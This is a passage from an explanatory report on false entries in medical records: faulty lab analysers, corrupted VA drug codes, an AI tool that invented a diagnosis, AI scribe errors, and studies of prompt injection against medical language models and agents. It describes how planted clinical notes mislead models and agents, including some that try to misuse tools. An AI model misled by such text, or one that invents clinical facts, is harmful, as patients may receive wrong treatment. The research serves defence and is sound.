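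Such attacks are probably rare, because few people have a motive for them and a hospital investigating an unexpected death might compare the record with the laboratory's own copy. The documented cases show only that when false clinical entries were worth money, people with access sold them and others found ways to use that access.

They also describe a different danger from the one network security mainly addresses. DeVuono's vaccination entries came from a registered nurse practitioner through the state's own system, and the Nice results came from a real laboratory. Even the false entries from the Angers nurse's account would have appeared to come from a real nurse. A receiving system that checked the login, the connection and any signature could have found all three valid. In Belluno, a sample of the girl's blood provided evidence that those checks could not.

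## Wrong records with no attacker: faulty tests, corrupted data and an invented summary

The blood test in Belluno was good evidence because the laboratory had measured the sample correctly. In 2024, laboratories in several parts of England were reporting results that were too high for a common diabetes test. Doctors told some people they had diabetes when they did not, even though nobody had lied, stolen a login or altered a message.

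### A diabetes test that read too high

The test, HbA1c, measures how much of a person's haemoglobin has glucose attached to it, which reflects their average blood sugar over the past two to three months. British doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes at 48 millimoles per mole or more, and treat 42 to 47 as a warning range called prediabetes. If a machine reads three units too high, someone with a true value of 46 gets a result of 49 and may well be diagnosed with diabetes.

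The machine in this case was the Premier Hb9210, made by Trinity Biotech. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received the first reports in April 2024, and the company sent UK users three safety notices, according to Particle.news' *NHS Orders 55,000 Diabetes Retests After Faulty Lab Machines Trigger False Results*. Bedfordshire Hospitals was the first NHS trust to report a problem, with up to 11,000 patients possibly affected. HSJ, a trade publication for health service managers, reported that Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells then identified about 1,500 people for retesting.

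The MHRA published its own notice, *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser*, on 22 July 2025, about 15 months after the first reports. It acknowledges that the bias had led to incorrect diagnoses of diabetes and prediabetes. In September, The Independent's *Error means 55,000 patients require diabetes retests after potential misdiagnoses* reported that at least 55,000 tests needed repeating. Sixteen hospital trusts had used the machines. NHS England would not name them all, so HSJ identified them from laboratories' accreditation certificates, according to Patient Safety Learning. All the affected sites have since replaced or recalibrated their machines.

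The 55,000 people needed a new test, but many of them will have had the right diagnosis. Nobody has a firm count of the wrong diagnoses. NHS England recorded 10,000 more diagnoses of type 2 diabetes in 2024 than it had projected, an excess of 4%, according to GB News' *Diabetes alert as testing mistake leaves 55,000 patients in need*. Some of that excess could have come from more testing, so NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) HbA1c analyser issue detailed analysis file* takes a better approach. It compares new diagnoses at practices that used an affected laboratory with those at a control group.

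Some patients took metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, without needing it, according to Medical Brief's *New tests for 55 000 UK diabetes patients after diagnostic error*. NHS leaders called the clinical risk low. That seems fair for the drug, which upsets the stomach more often than it causes serious harm. But a diabetes diagnosis also brings yearly checks, questions from insurers and worry, and it stays in the record until somebody removes it.

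The MHRA notice describes the analyser as a device for monitoring people who already have diabetes. GPs were also using its results to diagnose diabetes, where a small bias matters much more. In a letter to GPs, BHRUT (2025), the hospital trust for Barking, Havering and Redbridge in London, confirmed that HbA1c testing was still appropriate for monitoring patients already diagnosed. GPs would have had trouble applying this distinction earlier, because a result normally arrives as a number and a unit, without the analyser's model or approved use.

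A digital signature could not have exposed the error, because the result was genuine and unaltered, and a telephone call to the laboratory would have produced the same number. Comparing the result with the patient's earlier ones would not have helped either, since a gradual rise in HbA1c from 45 to 48 is typical of early diabetes. Doctors usually repeat the test before diagnosing someone who has no symptoms, but if the second sample goes to the same laboratory, the same bias will seem to confirm the first result.

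A different kind of test, such as fasting glucose, might have given a conflicting result. Otherwise, the error was visible only when comparing results across many patients or when two laboratories measured the same sample. An agent that handles one patient's result at a time sees neither comparison.

The retest results can also be misread. Under BHRUT's *SOP for Primary Care for managing patients affected by potentially unreliable HbA1c* (2025), the patient books a new blood test, the result goes to the GP practice automatically, and the trust separately emails lists of the patients involved. The email explains that the diabetes diagnosis may be wrong, but it arrives outside the record. To software that reads only the record, a normal HbA1c in a patient with a diabetes code and a metformin prescription looks like well-controlled diabetes.

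NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a survey of suppliers to practices in South East England, counted 75 sites using software to process test results, with products that file the normal ones. Unless its rules made an exception for recalled patients, even simple software like this could file the normal result that should have removed the diagnosis, without a doctor seeing it.

### Wrong drug identifiers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

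The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is moving its hospitals, a few at a time, from its old record system, VistA, to one from Oracle Health. A veteran may therefore be treated at hospitals that use different systems. A central store, the Health Data Repository, passes the veteran's medication and allergy information between the two systems.

Each drug has a unique identifier, which the receiving system uses to tell what the patient takes and to warn about allergies or dangerous combinations. An error in Oracle's code sent wrong identifiers to the repository. This happened when the VA's mail-order pharmacy filled certain prescriptions, according to Healthcare IT News' *OIG flags active medication list issues in VA EHR*. Hospitals on VistA then received inaccurate information about patients from the new sites, as the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), described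 in 2024 in *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally*.

If the identifier is wrong, VistA may check a new prescription against a drug the patient does not take and miss one they do take. The doctor then sees no warning, just as with a safe prescription.

About 250,000 veterans had medication orders or drug allergies recorded in the new system by September 2023 and so might have been at risk, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Finds Patient Safety Issues With EHR Pharmacy Transition*. The mail-order data was still wrong for about 120,000 when David Case, the deputy inspector general, testified to a House subcommittee in February 2024.

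Case also described a veteran with a brain injury, post-traumatic stress disorder and adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of a vital hormone. U.S. Medicine reports that a hospital on the new system had prescribed prednisone, a steroid that can replace the hormone. The veteran then went to a rehabilitation unit that used VistA, which did not show the prescription. The veteran got worse over five days and needed emergency treatment, according to SOFREP's *A quarter of a million VA patients may get the wrong meds*. This is a single case, but people with adrenal insufficiency can die if they go without the steroid.

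This was an integrity fault, but a signature would have revealed it only if the software had signed the data before the identifier went wrong. An ordinary test, entering a prescription in one system and checking whether the same drug appeared in the other, would have been more useful. Case said that Oracle and the VA office running the project had not tested whether medication and allergy data was accurate once it reached the repository, according to FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says*.

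Oracle corrected the software, but not the identifiers it had already sent, some of which dated from October 2020. The Hospitalist reports that in November 2023 a VA pharmacy council said it had withdrawn its request for corrected data. The council presumed that the remaining wrong identifiers would expire by early April 2024. Withdrawing the request may have saved some work, but it left clinicians for several more months with data the VA knew was wrong.

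In the meantime, the VA's health service sent clinicians recommendations for reducing the risk, which the inspector general called "non-sustainable". A doctor who can't rely on the automatic warnings has to find another way to check what each patient takes, such as asking them or opening the other hospital's record, and has to remember which patients need this. At the time of the report, nobody had told the affected veterans, who were best placed to mention a missing drug.

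VA OIG has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented. In November 2024 it closed the one on notifying patients; in February 2025, the one on correcting the repository's data; in May 2025, the one on reviewing affected patients for harm; and in August 2025, the last two, on pharmacy safety and usability. None of this includes a count of veterans harmed. In another report that month, VA OIG (2025) stressed the need to test the connections between the new system, VistA and outside providers at the sites it examined.

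An agent renewing prescriptions at a VistA hospital would probably have relied on these identifiers more than on a faxed letter, since they came from the VA's own system in a standard format. A wrong code gives a language model even fewer signs of error to detect than a badly worded sentence does. Asking patients to confirm their medicines before a renewal would have caught some of the errors, provided the agent referred any disagreement to a pharmacist instead of following the record.

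### A diagnosis from "Health Hospital"

In London, the false information came from software for handling incoming letters. Anima, a British company, sells practices a tool called Annie. According to the company's website (Anima, 2024), Annie reads a document, matches it to a patient and writes a short summary, with suggested clinical codes and tasks. The codes are standard labels for diagnoses and treatments that let other software find patients who are due for a check. According to NHS England's survey, 93 practices in South East England used Anima's document software in 2025.

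A healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. He assumed it was an administrative error. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, a nurse asked him about the diagnosis. They looked at his record and found summaries written by AI. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports the case for Fortune, which reviewed the records.

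The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. A summary from around the same time, marked as generated by Annie, did not mention the tonsillitis. Instead, it described chest pain and breathlessness, probably from coronary artery disease, and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes late the previous year. It also listed drugs and doses. The letter had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode.

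Nobody has publicly explained why the software's summary described heart disease instead of tonsillitis, and Anima did not answer Fortune's questions. The address looks like filler from a sample letter. The model may have had little or no readable text to summarise and written a typical hospital letter instead.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who answered for the health service, called it a "one-off case of human error". A medical summariser, a staff member who condenses incoming documents for the record, had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble said that the practice made limited use of supervised AI, that Annie only suggested a summary and codes, and that a person reviewed every document before filing it.

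Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when software produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee added that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong.

Both accounts are probably right. If Noble's is accurate, the summariser read the draft and saw that it was false. The failure came afterwards, because the software still held the false version and let someone save it. Staff in a busy practice get distracted, so a safeguard that depends on them saving the right file will sometimes fail. Anima could reduce that risk by discarding a draft once a reviewer starts to replace it. Checking the sender against a list of real hospitals would also have stopped this summary, but not one that gave the same invented details under a real hospital's address.

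It is harder to accept that the error was a "one-off". The practice learned of it because the false diabetes diagnosis led to an invitation letter to the patient. If Annie had invented only the heart disease, he might not have received a letter, and the entry could have stayed in his record until a doctor treated him for chest pain.

Review time also matters. Anima (2025) reports that one group of practices cut the time per document from 4 minutes 24 seconds to about 2 minutes after a three-month trial, and later to less than a minute. Much of the saving may come from not having to type. But the reviewer still has to read a hospital letter, compare it with the summary and check the codes in under a minute. Studies of how well people catch AI errors give reason to doubt that reviewers always will.

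The eye screening was a minor harm, and the man never needed to attend. But the invitation came from outside the practice, apparently because of the false diagnosis, and whoever sent it had no reason to open the hospital letter. The man told Fortune that he still wanted the NHS to use AI, with stringent oversight.

### Class I, Class IIa or no device at all

Whether anyone outside Anima had to check Annie's safety depends on whether Annie counts as a medical device and, if so, which class it falls into. In Great Britain, manufacturers can register low-risk Class I devices themselves, but an independent approved body has to examine the evidence for a Class IIa device and certify it.

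Nolan reported that Annie was registered as Class I, and that a clinician needs to review the output of such tools before it enters the record. It is somewhat unclear from Anima's pages which function the registration covered. Anima's *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025) describes the Class I registration as being for its voice tool, which listens to consultations. Anima's page about its Class I status describes an online questionnaire that directs patients to suitable care. Neither page mentions summaries of incoming letters.

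NHS England's South East region treated software that files and codes letters as administrative, and therefore not a medical device. It still expected manufacturers to follow DCB0129, a clinical safety standard that requires a list of hazards and a reasoned case that the product is safe. Suppliers did not consistently provide this evidence, even though their tools change patients' records directly. Practices buy these products individually and are responsible for the safety checks, which are demanding for a small surgery.

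The rules for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, have changed back and forth. In June 2025 NHS England said that any scribe producing summaries had to be at least a Class I medical device, and Class IIa if it recommended diagnoses or treatments. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that summarising gives software a medical purpose because it changes the original text. He knew of at least one company rushing to get Class IIa certification. On 1 July 2026, TORTUS (2026) announced that its scribe was the first in the UK to be certified as Class IIa.

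Four weeks later, the MHRA decided that many scribes were not devices. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) excludes software from the device rules if its only purpose is to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter, or suggest codes for conditions that someone explicitly mentioned, as long as a clinician reviews the result. A product that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a device, as is an agent that saves its notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself. Class IIa covers software that provides a diagnosis or decisive information for one, among other cases.

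The guidance covers voice tools, whereas Annie reads letters. If the MHRA applied the same reasoning to both, a tool that only summarises a letter and suggests the codes stated in it would probably need neither class. Inventing a diagnosis would not change that, because the MHRA looks at what the manufacturer intends and claims. An unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose, but manufacturers are expected to design against known hazards such as invented information.

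There is a sensible case for this approach, since a word processor can also produce a wrong letter, and requiring outside certification for every tool that drafts text would keep some useful ones away from clinicians. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were nonetheless dismayed, partly because the guidance relies on doctors to judge products they have not been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) warned that regulators might treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. The MHRA's own examples support this concern, since a scribe that falls outside the rules becomes a device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis, even though the software is identical.

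Under Class IIa, an outside assessor might have asked what happened to a draft after a reviewer rejected it, and might have tested the software with an unreadable letter. The classification would not have stopped a distracted person from saving the wrong version.

The guidance depends heavily on review. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter published the same day, NHS England and the MHRA hold users responsible for checking anything these tools produce before relying on it. They also expect the tools to become able to order medicines and tests. According to MedDeviceGuide, England's health safety investigators are examining voice tools in hospitals and should report in summer 2027.

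### AI-written letters arriving at another provider

If an AI scribe also writes the letter to the patient's GP, its mistakes can end up in that letter. On 31 August 2026 the Guardian reported errors collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes several. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the word "null" from the result. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

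In a fourth case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In England that request would usually go to the GP. An omission like this may be the hardest error for the next provider to notice, because the document still looks complete. An agent at the GP practice could read every sentence correctly and still have no reason to arrange the prescription, so the patient might not discover the problem until the tablets ran out.

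How often this happens is uncertain. *One note in three*, an August 2026 preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations. In one test described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. Ontario's auditor general found that scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), but those findings drew on only two simulated conversations.

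Doctors who use AI scribes report both errors and better notes. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used one. Among these users, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications, yet 55% rated the documentation better than their standard notes. These figures exclude errors that doctors didn't notice, and early adopters may rate a product more highly than others would.

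Doctors made mistakes in letters before they had AI scribes. Healthwatch England accepts in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that nobody yet knows whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. One patient told it that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Others found mistakes that staff had missed, including a healthcare professional who spotted a wrong diagnosis in their own summary.

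A letter with such a mistake can pass every check of origin and integrity, and the receiving practice may not know that software drafted it. Labelling AI-written letters would help a little, but if most letters carry the label, staff will still have little idea which ones to question.

Anima now offers a scribe that drafts referral letters, alongside its tool for reading incoming ones. A person is supposed to review what each tool writes. The clinician who sends a letter can check it against the conversation, but staff at the receiving practice can check the summary only against the letter. If the word "null" is already missing from the letter, an accurate summary will repeat the false diagnosis, and the reviewer will find that it matches the letter.

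The patient is often the only recipient of the letter who was also at the appointment. Healthwatch England found that some errors may stay in the record unless the patient catches them, so it makes sense to send patients their letters and give them an easy way to object. This won't work equally well for everyone. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI-generated notes on the NHS app did not match what they had meant to tell their GP, and that GPs were unwilling to accommodate their communication needs or even unaware of them.

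## What happens when a model reads a false statement in a record

A letter that has lost the word "null" shows no sign of the error. Many false statements are easier to catch because they conflict with the rest of the record or with ordinary medical knowledge. Researchers have tested whether language models catch them by adding false text to patient descriptions and comparing the models' answers with and without it.

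### Agents that discuss a case

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, asked whether it helps to have several AI agents discuss a case, as doctors do at a case conference. They took 591 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient or a medical situation, and the researchers followed each description with a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They adapted eight kinds of passage from earlier research, two that gave the model instructions and six that tried to persuade it. An attack counted as successful only if a system that had answered correctly without the passage switched to the answer the passage argued for.

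The researchers tested two multi-agent systems. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and gives it to one agent or a team. MedAgents assembles agents in the roles of different specialists, who revise a joint report until they agree. The underlying models were Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download and are much smaller than the leading commercial models. They also tested each model alone.

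The table shows how often the added passage succeeded, averaged over all eight kinds.

| System | No defence | Best existing defence | New defence by Sakib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama alone | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

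Discussion among agents did not consistently protect against the false passage. It misled MedAgents running on Qwen less often than Qwen alone, but still in about one case in five. With Llama, MDAgents did worse than the model alone.

A group can correct a mistake when some members disagree with it. Here every agent read the same record, so the passage pushed them all towards the same wrong answer. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team's agents agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five records without the passage, and for almost two thirds with it. Agents might do better if some read different material, such as the patient's earlier letters, but neither system works that way.

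### Defences that look for instructions

Most existing defences against prompt injection try to find text that tells the model what to do, or to stop the model from obeying it. The simplest, a warning in the prompt, lowered the attack success rate against MDAgents from 27% to 19% with Qwen but made no difference with Llama. A version of Llama trained to resist injection was only slightly harder to mislead and much worse at medicine, answering 62% of the unaltered questions correctly in MDAgents, compared with 81% for ordinary Llama. PromptArmor, which finds suspicious text and removes it before the model answers, was the best of the existing defences, but attacks still succeeded 10–24% of the time.

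These defences had the most trouble with passages that read like ordinary clinical notes. One kind presented the wrong answer as the consensus of a team of specialists. In one case, such a note changed MDAgents' recommendation for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment with zidovudine to reassurance. Even when MDAgents used whichever existing defence worked best against these notes, they succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The best existing defences did stop passages that gave instructions, but a colleague's opinion contains no instruction for a filter to detect, and removing every opinion would leave very little of most medical letters.

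Yet the models often rejected the false passages when asked to check them. After a system followed a passage, Sakib and colleagues showed it to the same model again and asked the model to judge it against the patient's findings. The models rejected 84–89% of these passages. Part of the difference may come from the question itself, since asking whether a statement is justified invites doubt. But if a model gives a better answer when asked to check, it makes sense to build the check into the system.

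### Testing each judgement against the findings

Doctors often separate findings (symptoms, examination results and test results) from judgements (diagnoses, recommendations and instructions) in their notes. The new defence makes the same division after the system has given its first answer.

A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgement. A larger model then looks for any judgement that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If there is none, the system keeps its answer, because text that doesn't support an answer probably didn't cause it. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgement against the findings and its own medical knowledge, this time without access to the system's answer. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again using the rest of the record.

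In the newborn's case, the check kept a true statement that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk, and deleted the note that favoured reassurance. MDAgents then recommended zidovudine again.

The defence lowered the success rate of false notes on MedQA to about 4–7% and changed accuracy on unaltered questions by less than one percentage point. Much of this reduction comes from separating the findings from the judgements. When the model could check judgements against the whole record, the false note could serve as evidence for itself, and the specialist-consensus note succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%. The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records.

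The defence is less effective against an attacker who can keep trying. In a test on 100 cases, an attacker who saw each answer and could rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. A clinic would usually be easier to defend, because the sender of a letter doesn't normally see the model's answer.

A more everyday drawback is that the defence removes some true statements. Adding a note that supported the correct answer raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but the defence reduced this to 93%. On a much harder set of questions, the true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%. The model could confirm a note only if it had the relevant medical knowledge, so it tended to discard advice on the questions it was least able to answer unaided.

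That would be a serious drawback for incoming letters. A GP refers a patient to a specialist because the specialist knows more, so the specialist's opinion is the most valuable part of the reply. Letters also often state an old diagnosis without the tests that led to it, so the model would have little to check it against. An agent could keep most of the benefit by showing a doubtful judgement to a clinician instead of deleting it.

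The check also leaves open whether the sender of a well-supported recommendation has the authority to have it carried out.

### When the finding is false

The defence treats every finding as true. Sakib and colleagues state that it does not cover injected text that changes a finding, such as a laboratory value, and that someone has to check such a value at its source. If a damaged sample produced the potassium result of 6.8, the model would use the number as evidence. If a doctor had written that the result was probably wrong, the model might even delete that note because the findings did not appear to support it.

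Models also do not reliably question false details unprompted. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 doctor-designed cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a disease, a physical sign or a laboratory value. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50–82% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, it lowered the rate from 53% to 23%.

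Those models are now old, and writing a paragraph about an invented disease is less serious than treating someone for it. But some of these details were easier to catch than a false potassium result would be. A model with enough medical knowledge could recognise that a disease does not exist, while a false potassium of 6.8 would be plausible because real patients sometimes have that level.

### Commercial models

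Larger commercial models are easy to mislead too, although some are much better than others. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These three came out in early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger models. The researchers added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. When a model had answered the original question correctly, the false sentence led it to a wrong answer 52% of the time on average.

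Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the original questions, at 84%, but switched to a wrong answer in 65% of the cases it had got right. GPT-5.4 did so in 36% of such cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%. More time to reason helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly but made both Gemini models tested easier to mislead. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical data, did no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital therefore can't infer from a high exam score, or from the word "medical" in a model's name, that the model won't be misled by a false letter.

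The models did much better in another version of the test, where the researchers supplied a true sentence supporting the correct answer along with false sentences supporting all the others. The average failure rate dropped to 19%, and the stronger commercial models stayed below 10%. A real record often contains evidence against a false statement, so it may be less likely to mislead a model than a short exam question is, but it will seldom contain a sentence that points so directly to the right answer.

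The apparent source of a false claim made a large difference. Claims that seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, misled the models in 70% of cases, compared with 65% for claims with no source and 19% for claims that seemed to come from the patient. The models seem to discount what patients say more than they defer to official sources. This helped here because the claims were false, but it would be a mistake when a patient correctly tells the clinic that the diagnosis in their letter is wrong, which is how some AI scribe errors come to light.

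Omar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later study using real hospital discharge summaries. They added one false recommendation to each summary and also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios written by doctors, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the false recommendations fooled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations did. Reuters counts 20 models in the study, though Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with some exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

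Zhou and colleagues also tried two remedies. Warning the models that added medical text might be false lowered the failure rate by 10–14 percentage points, which still left many wrong answers. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources worked much better, cutting its failures on a small set of very hard questions from 82% to 16%. A smaller Gemini model still failed on 41% of them. Searching can expose a false guideline, because the real one is usually public, but it can't confirm a claim about a particular patient, such as a heart attack in March.

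Some of the wrong answers in this test may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions, and in 14 they were not satisfied that the original answer was still the best one. They judged the added sentence clearly false in only 65. A doctor taking the same exam might also defer to a guideline they had never heard of, so it would be useful to know how often doctors change their answers too.

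### How harmful the answers were

The panel also rated the models' answers to those 89 questions, and found that 34 (38%) were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. Counting only answers that two reviewers independently put in the worst category lowers the figure to 20%. At least 75 of the 89 answers were wrong, a much higher share than in the full test, so the 38% mainly describes how bad the answers are once a false sentence has misled a model, not how often a false sentence leads to a dangerous answer.

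Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, made the severity of harm their main measure. Their benchmark has 9,697 cases, most of them harmless or borderline questions for comparison. The rest contain injected text, either in the user's question or in a document the software retrieved for the model. The researchers tested 13 open models and had another model grade each answer for harm from 0 to 4.

With no defence, injected text in the question led to seriously harmful answers (grade 3 or 4) in 64–99% of cases, depending on the model. When the text was in a retrieved document, the range was 2–64%, or 53–92% if moderate harm is included. False text in a document therefore often made answers moderately rather than seriously harmful. These rates are biased upward because the researchers counted an answer as unsafe whenever the grading model's output was unusable, and only 73% of its gradings were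 valid.

A referral letter is more like a retrieved document than a user's question, so the lower rates for serious harm are the better guide to how models might respond to incoming mail. The distinction also matters for the most alarming results. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) got three small commercial models to give unsafe or unsuitable advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients. They then tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet five times each on one scenario. In 14 of the 15 attempts, the model recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. But the injected text was in the user's own message, which developers train models to follow. The experiment shows that strong models can give dangerous advice under attack, but it is much weaker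 evidence of how they handle a letter from a third party.

The defences in MPIB had uneven effects. One was an instruction to give the model's own rules priority over retrieved documents. In cases with retrieved documents, this instruction cut serious harm from 8% to 2% for the largest Qwen model but raised it from 64% to 72% for a small medical version of Llama. There were only about 64 of these cases per model, so the improvement for Qwen amounts to four answers. A hospital would need to test a defence on the model it uses, with many more cases.

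The defence by Sakib and colleagues also worked less well on the MPIB cases with injected documents than on exam questions. For MDAgents with Qwen, it lowered the share of answers with at least moderate harm from 27% to 14%. In these cases, the model has to write advice in its own words, which is closer to what a clinic would want than choosing from a list.

### An agent with tools

The models in these experiments only gave answers. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested agents that could also look up patients and use other software. Their job was to write hospital reports on fictitious patients, including reports on whether a patient had COVID-19. The five models tested were small and cheap, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

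In the original design, one agent could access all the data and tools. Kearns divided the work among several agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and added a filter for suspicious text. The new design also assembled prompts on the server, where users could not alter them. Kearns then ran 500 attacks on the two designs.

The new design cut the success rate from 22% to 2.5% for attacks that tried to make the agents do something outside their job, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool. No patient's record leaked under the new design. The models themselves were not much better at resisting these attacks. In six of the seven trials where it prevented the misuse of a tool, the model still tried to use the tool and the software blocked the attempt. This is good evidence for limiting an agent's permissions, which matters most in deciding which actions need a clinician's sign-off.

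The new design did almost nothing against false statements in the patient's notes that aimed to change the diagnosis, which succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with the old design and 22 of 30 with the new one. Two of these statements, written in the style of a doctor's note, fooled every model under both designs. The agent was supposed to use the notes when it wrote the report, so it could get the diagnosis wrong without using a forbidden tool or extra data. The new design did help when the false text came from a library of reference X-rays, reducing successes from 24 to 10 out of 50. Kearns suggests that this text passed through another agent before it reached the one writing the report, but did not log enough to confirm it.

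Referral agents have the same weakness, because a false statement about urgency can lead them to book the wrong appointment without exceeding their permissions.

Kearns proposes that software copy important values directly from the program that produced them into the finished report, so that the model cannot change them. The software would then compare the model's written summary with those values and send any mismatch to a person. This is sensible for laboratory results, which already arrive in labelled fields, though Kearns has not tested it. It would not help with a result that was false when it arrived, or with a referral letter whose important facts are all in the prose.

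The study is small, and Kearns ran each attack only once per model and design. Kearns scored the results alone, knowing which design had produced them, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results. These weaknesses probably don't explain the difference between stopping tool misuse and stopping a false diagnosis, because that difference is so large, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

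### From exam questions to a hospital inbox

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, which are short and usually have one correct answer. Nearly every detail in them matters, which may encourage a model to give weight to an added sentence. A real record can run to hundreds of pages. A model might overlook one false sentence in a record that long, or it might accept the sentence because nothing else in the record mentions the subject. The discharge summaries that Omar and colleagues used are more realistic, but the researchers wrote the false recommendations in them.

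All the experiments also start with the false text already in front of the model. Sakib and colleagues did not study how it would get into a record, and Lee, Jang and Choi put at least one poisoned document into every case with injected documents. A success rate of 61% is therefore how often the text works once it reaches the model. The risk to a patient also depends on how likely the text is to reach the model, what the agent may do in response and whether anyone notices.

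There is less evidence about agents that can change a record or place an order. MedAgentBench tests agents in a simulated EHR, but Zhou and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that contain no misleading text. The agents Kearns tested used tools but produced reports, which a doctor could still read before acting on them. An agent that orders a drug after misreading a note might get an error message or a pharmacist's query that makes it reconsider, or it might treat the accepted order as confirmation that the drug was right. These experiments can't show which is more common.

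None of these studies describes a real case in which text planted in a record changed a patient's care. Researchers who argue that the danger is serious would have had good reason to mention one, so publicly known cases are probably rare or absent. But such a case, like altered laboratory results, could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error.

Records certainly already contain mistakes made by staff and software. Annie gave a healthy man in London a false diabetes diagnosis without any injected text. Most of the experiments used text that argued for a particular wrong answer. Honest mistakes usually don't do that, so they may mislead models less often than the text in those experiments did. But in the test by Zhou and colleagues, a plain false statement misled the models almost as often as one that seemed to come from an authority. A wrong diagnosis in a hospital letter is also a plain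 false statement, and the hospital's name at the top may make a model more likely to accept it.

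## Prescribing by AI in Utah: doctors' checks relaxed in stages

None of the models in those experiments could send a prescription to a real pharmacy. Utah has approved pilots in which AI prescribes for real patients, under rules that set out when doctors can stop checking every decision.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time to test whether the rule should change, provided the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Doctronic, a New York company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, AI assesses a patient's acne and issues the first prescription for it. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

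### What each system may prescribe

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It cannot start a drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician in person or remotely.

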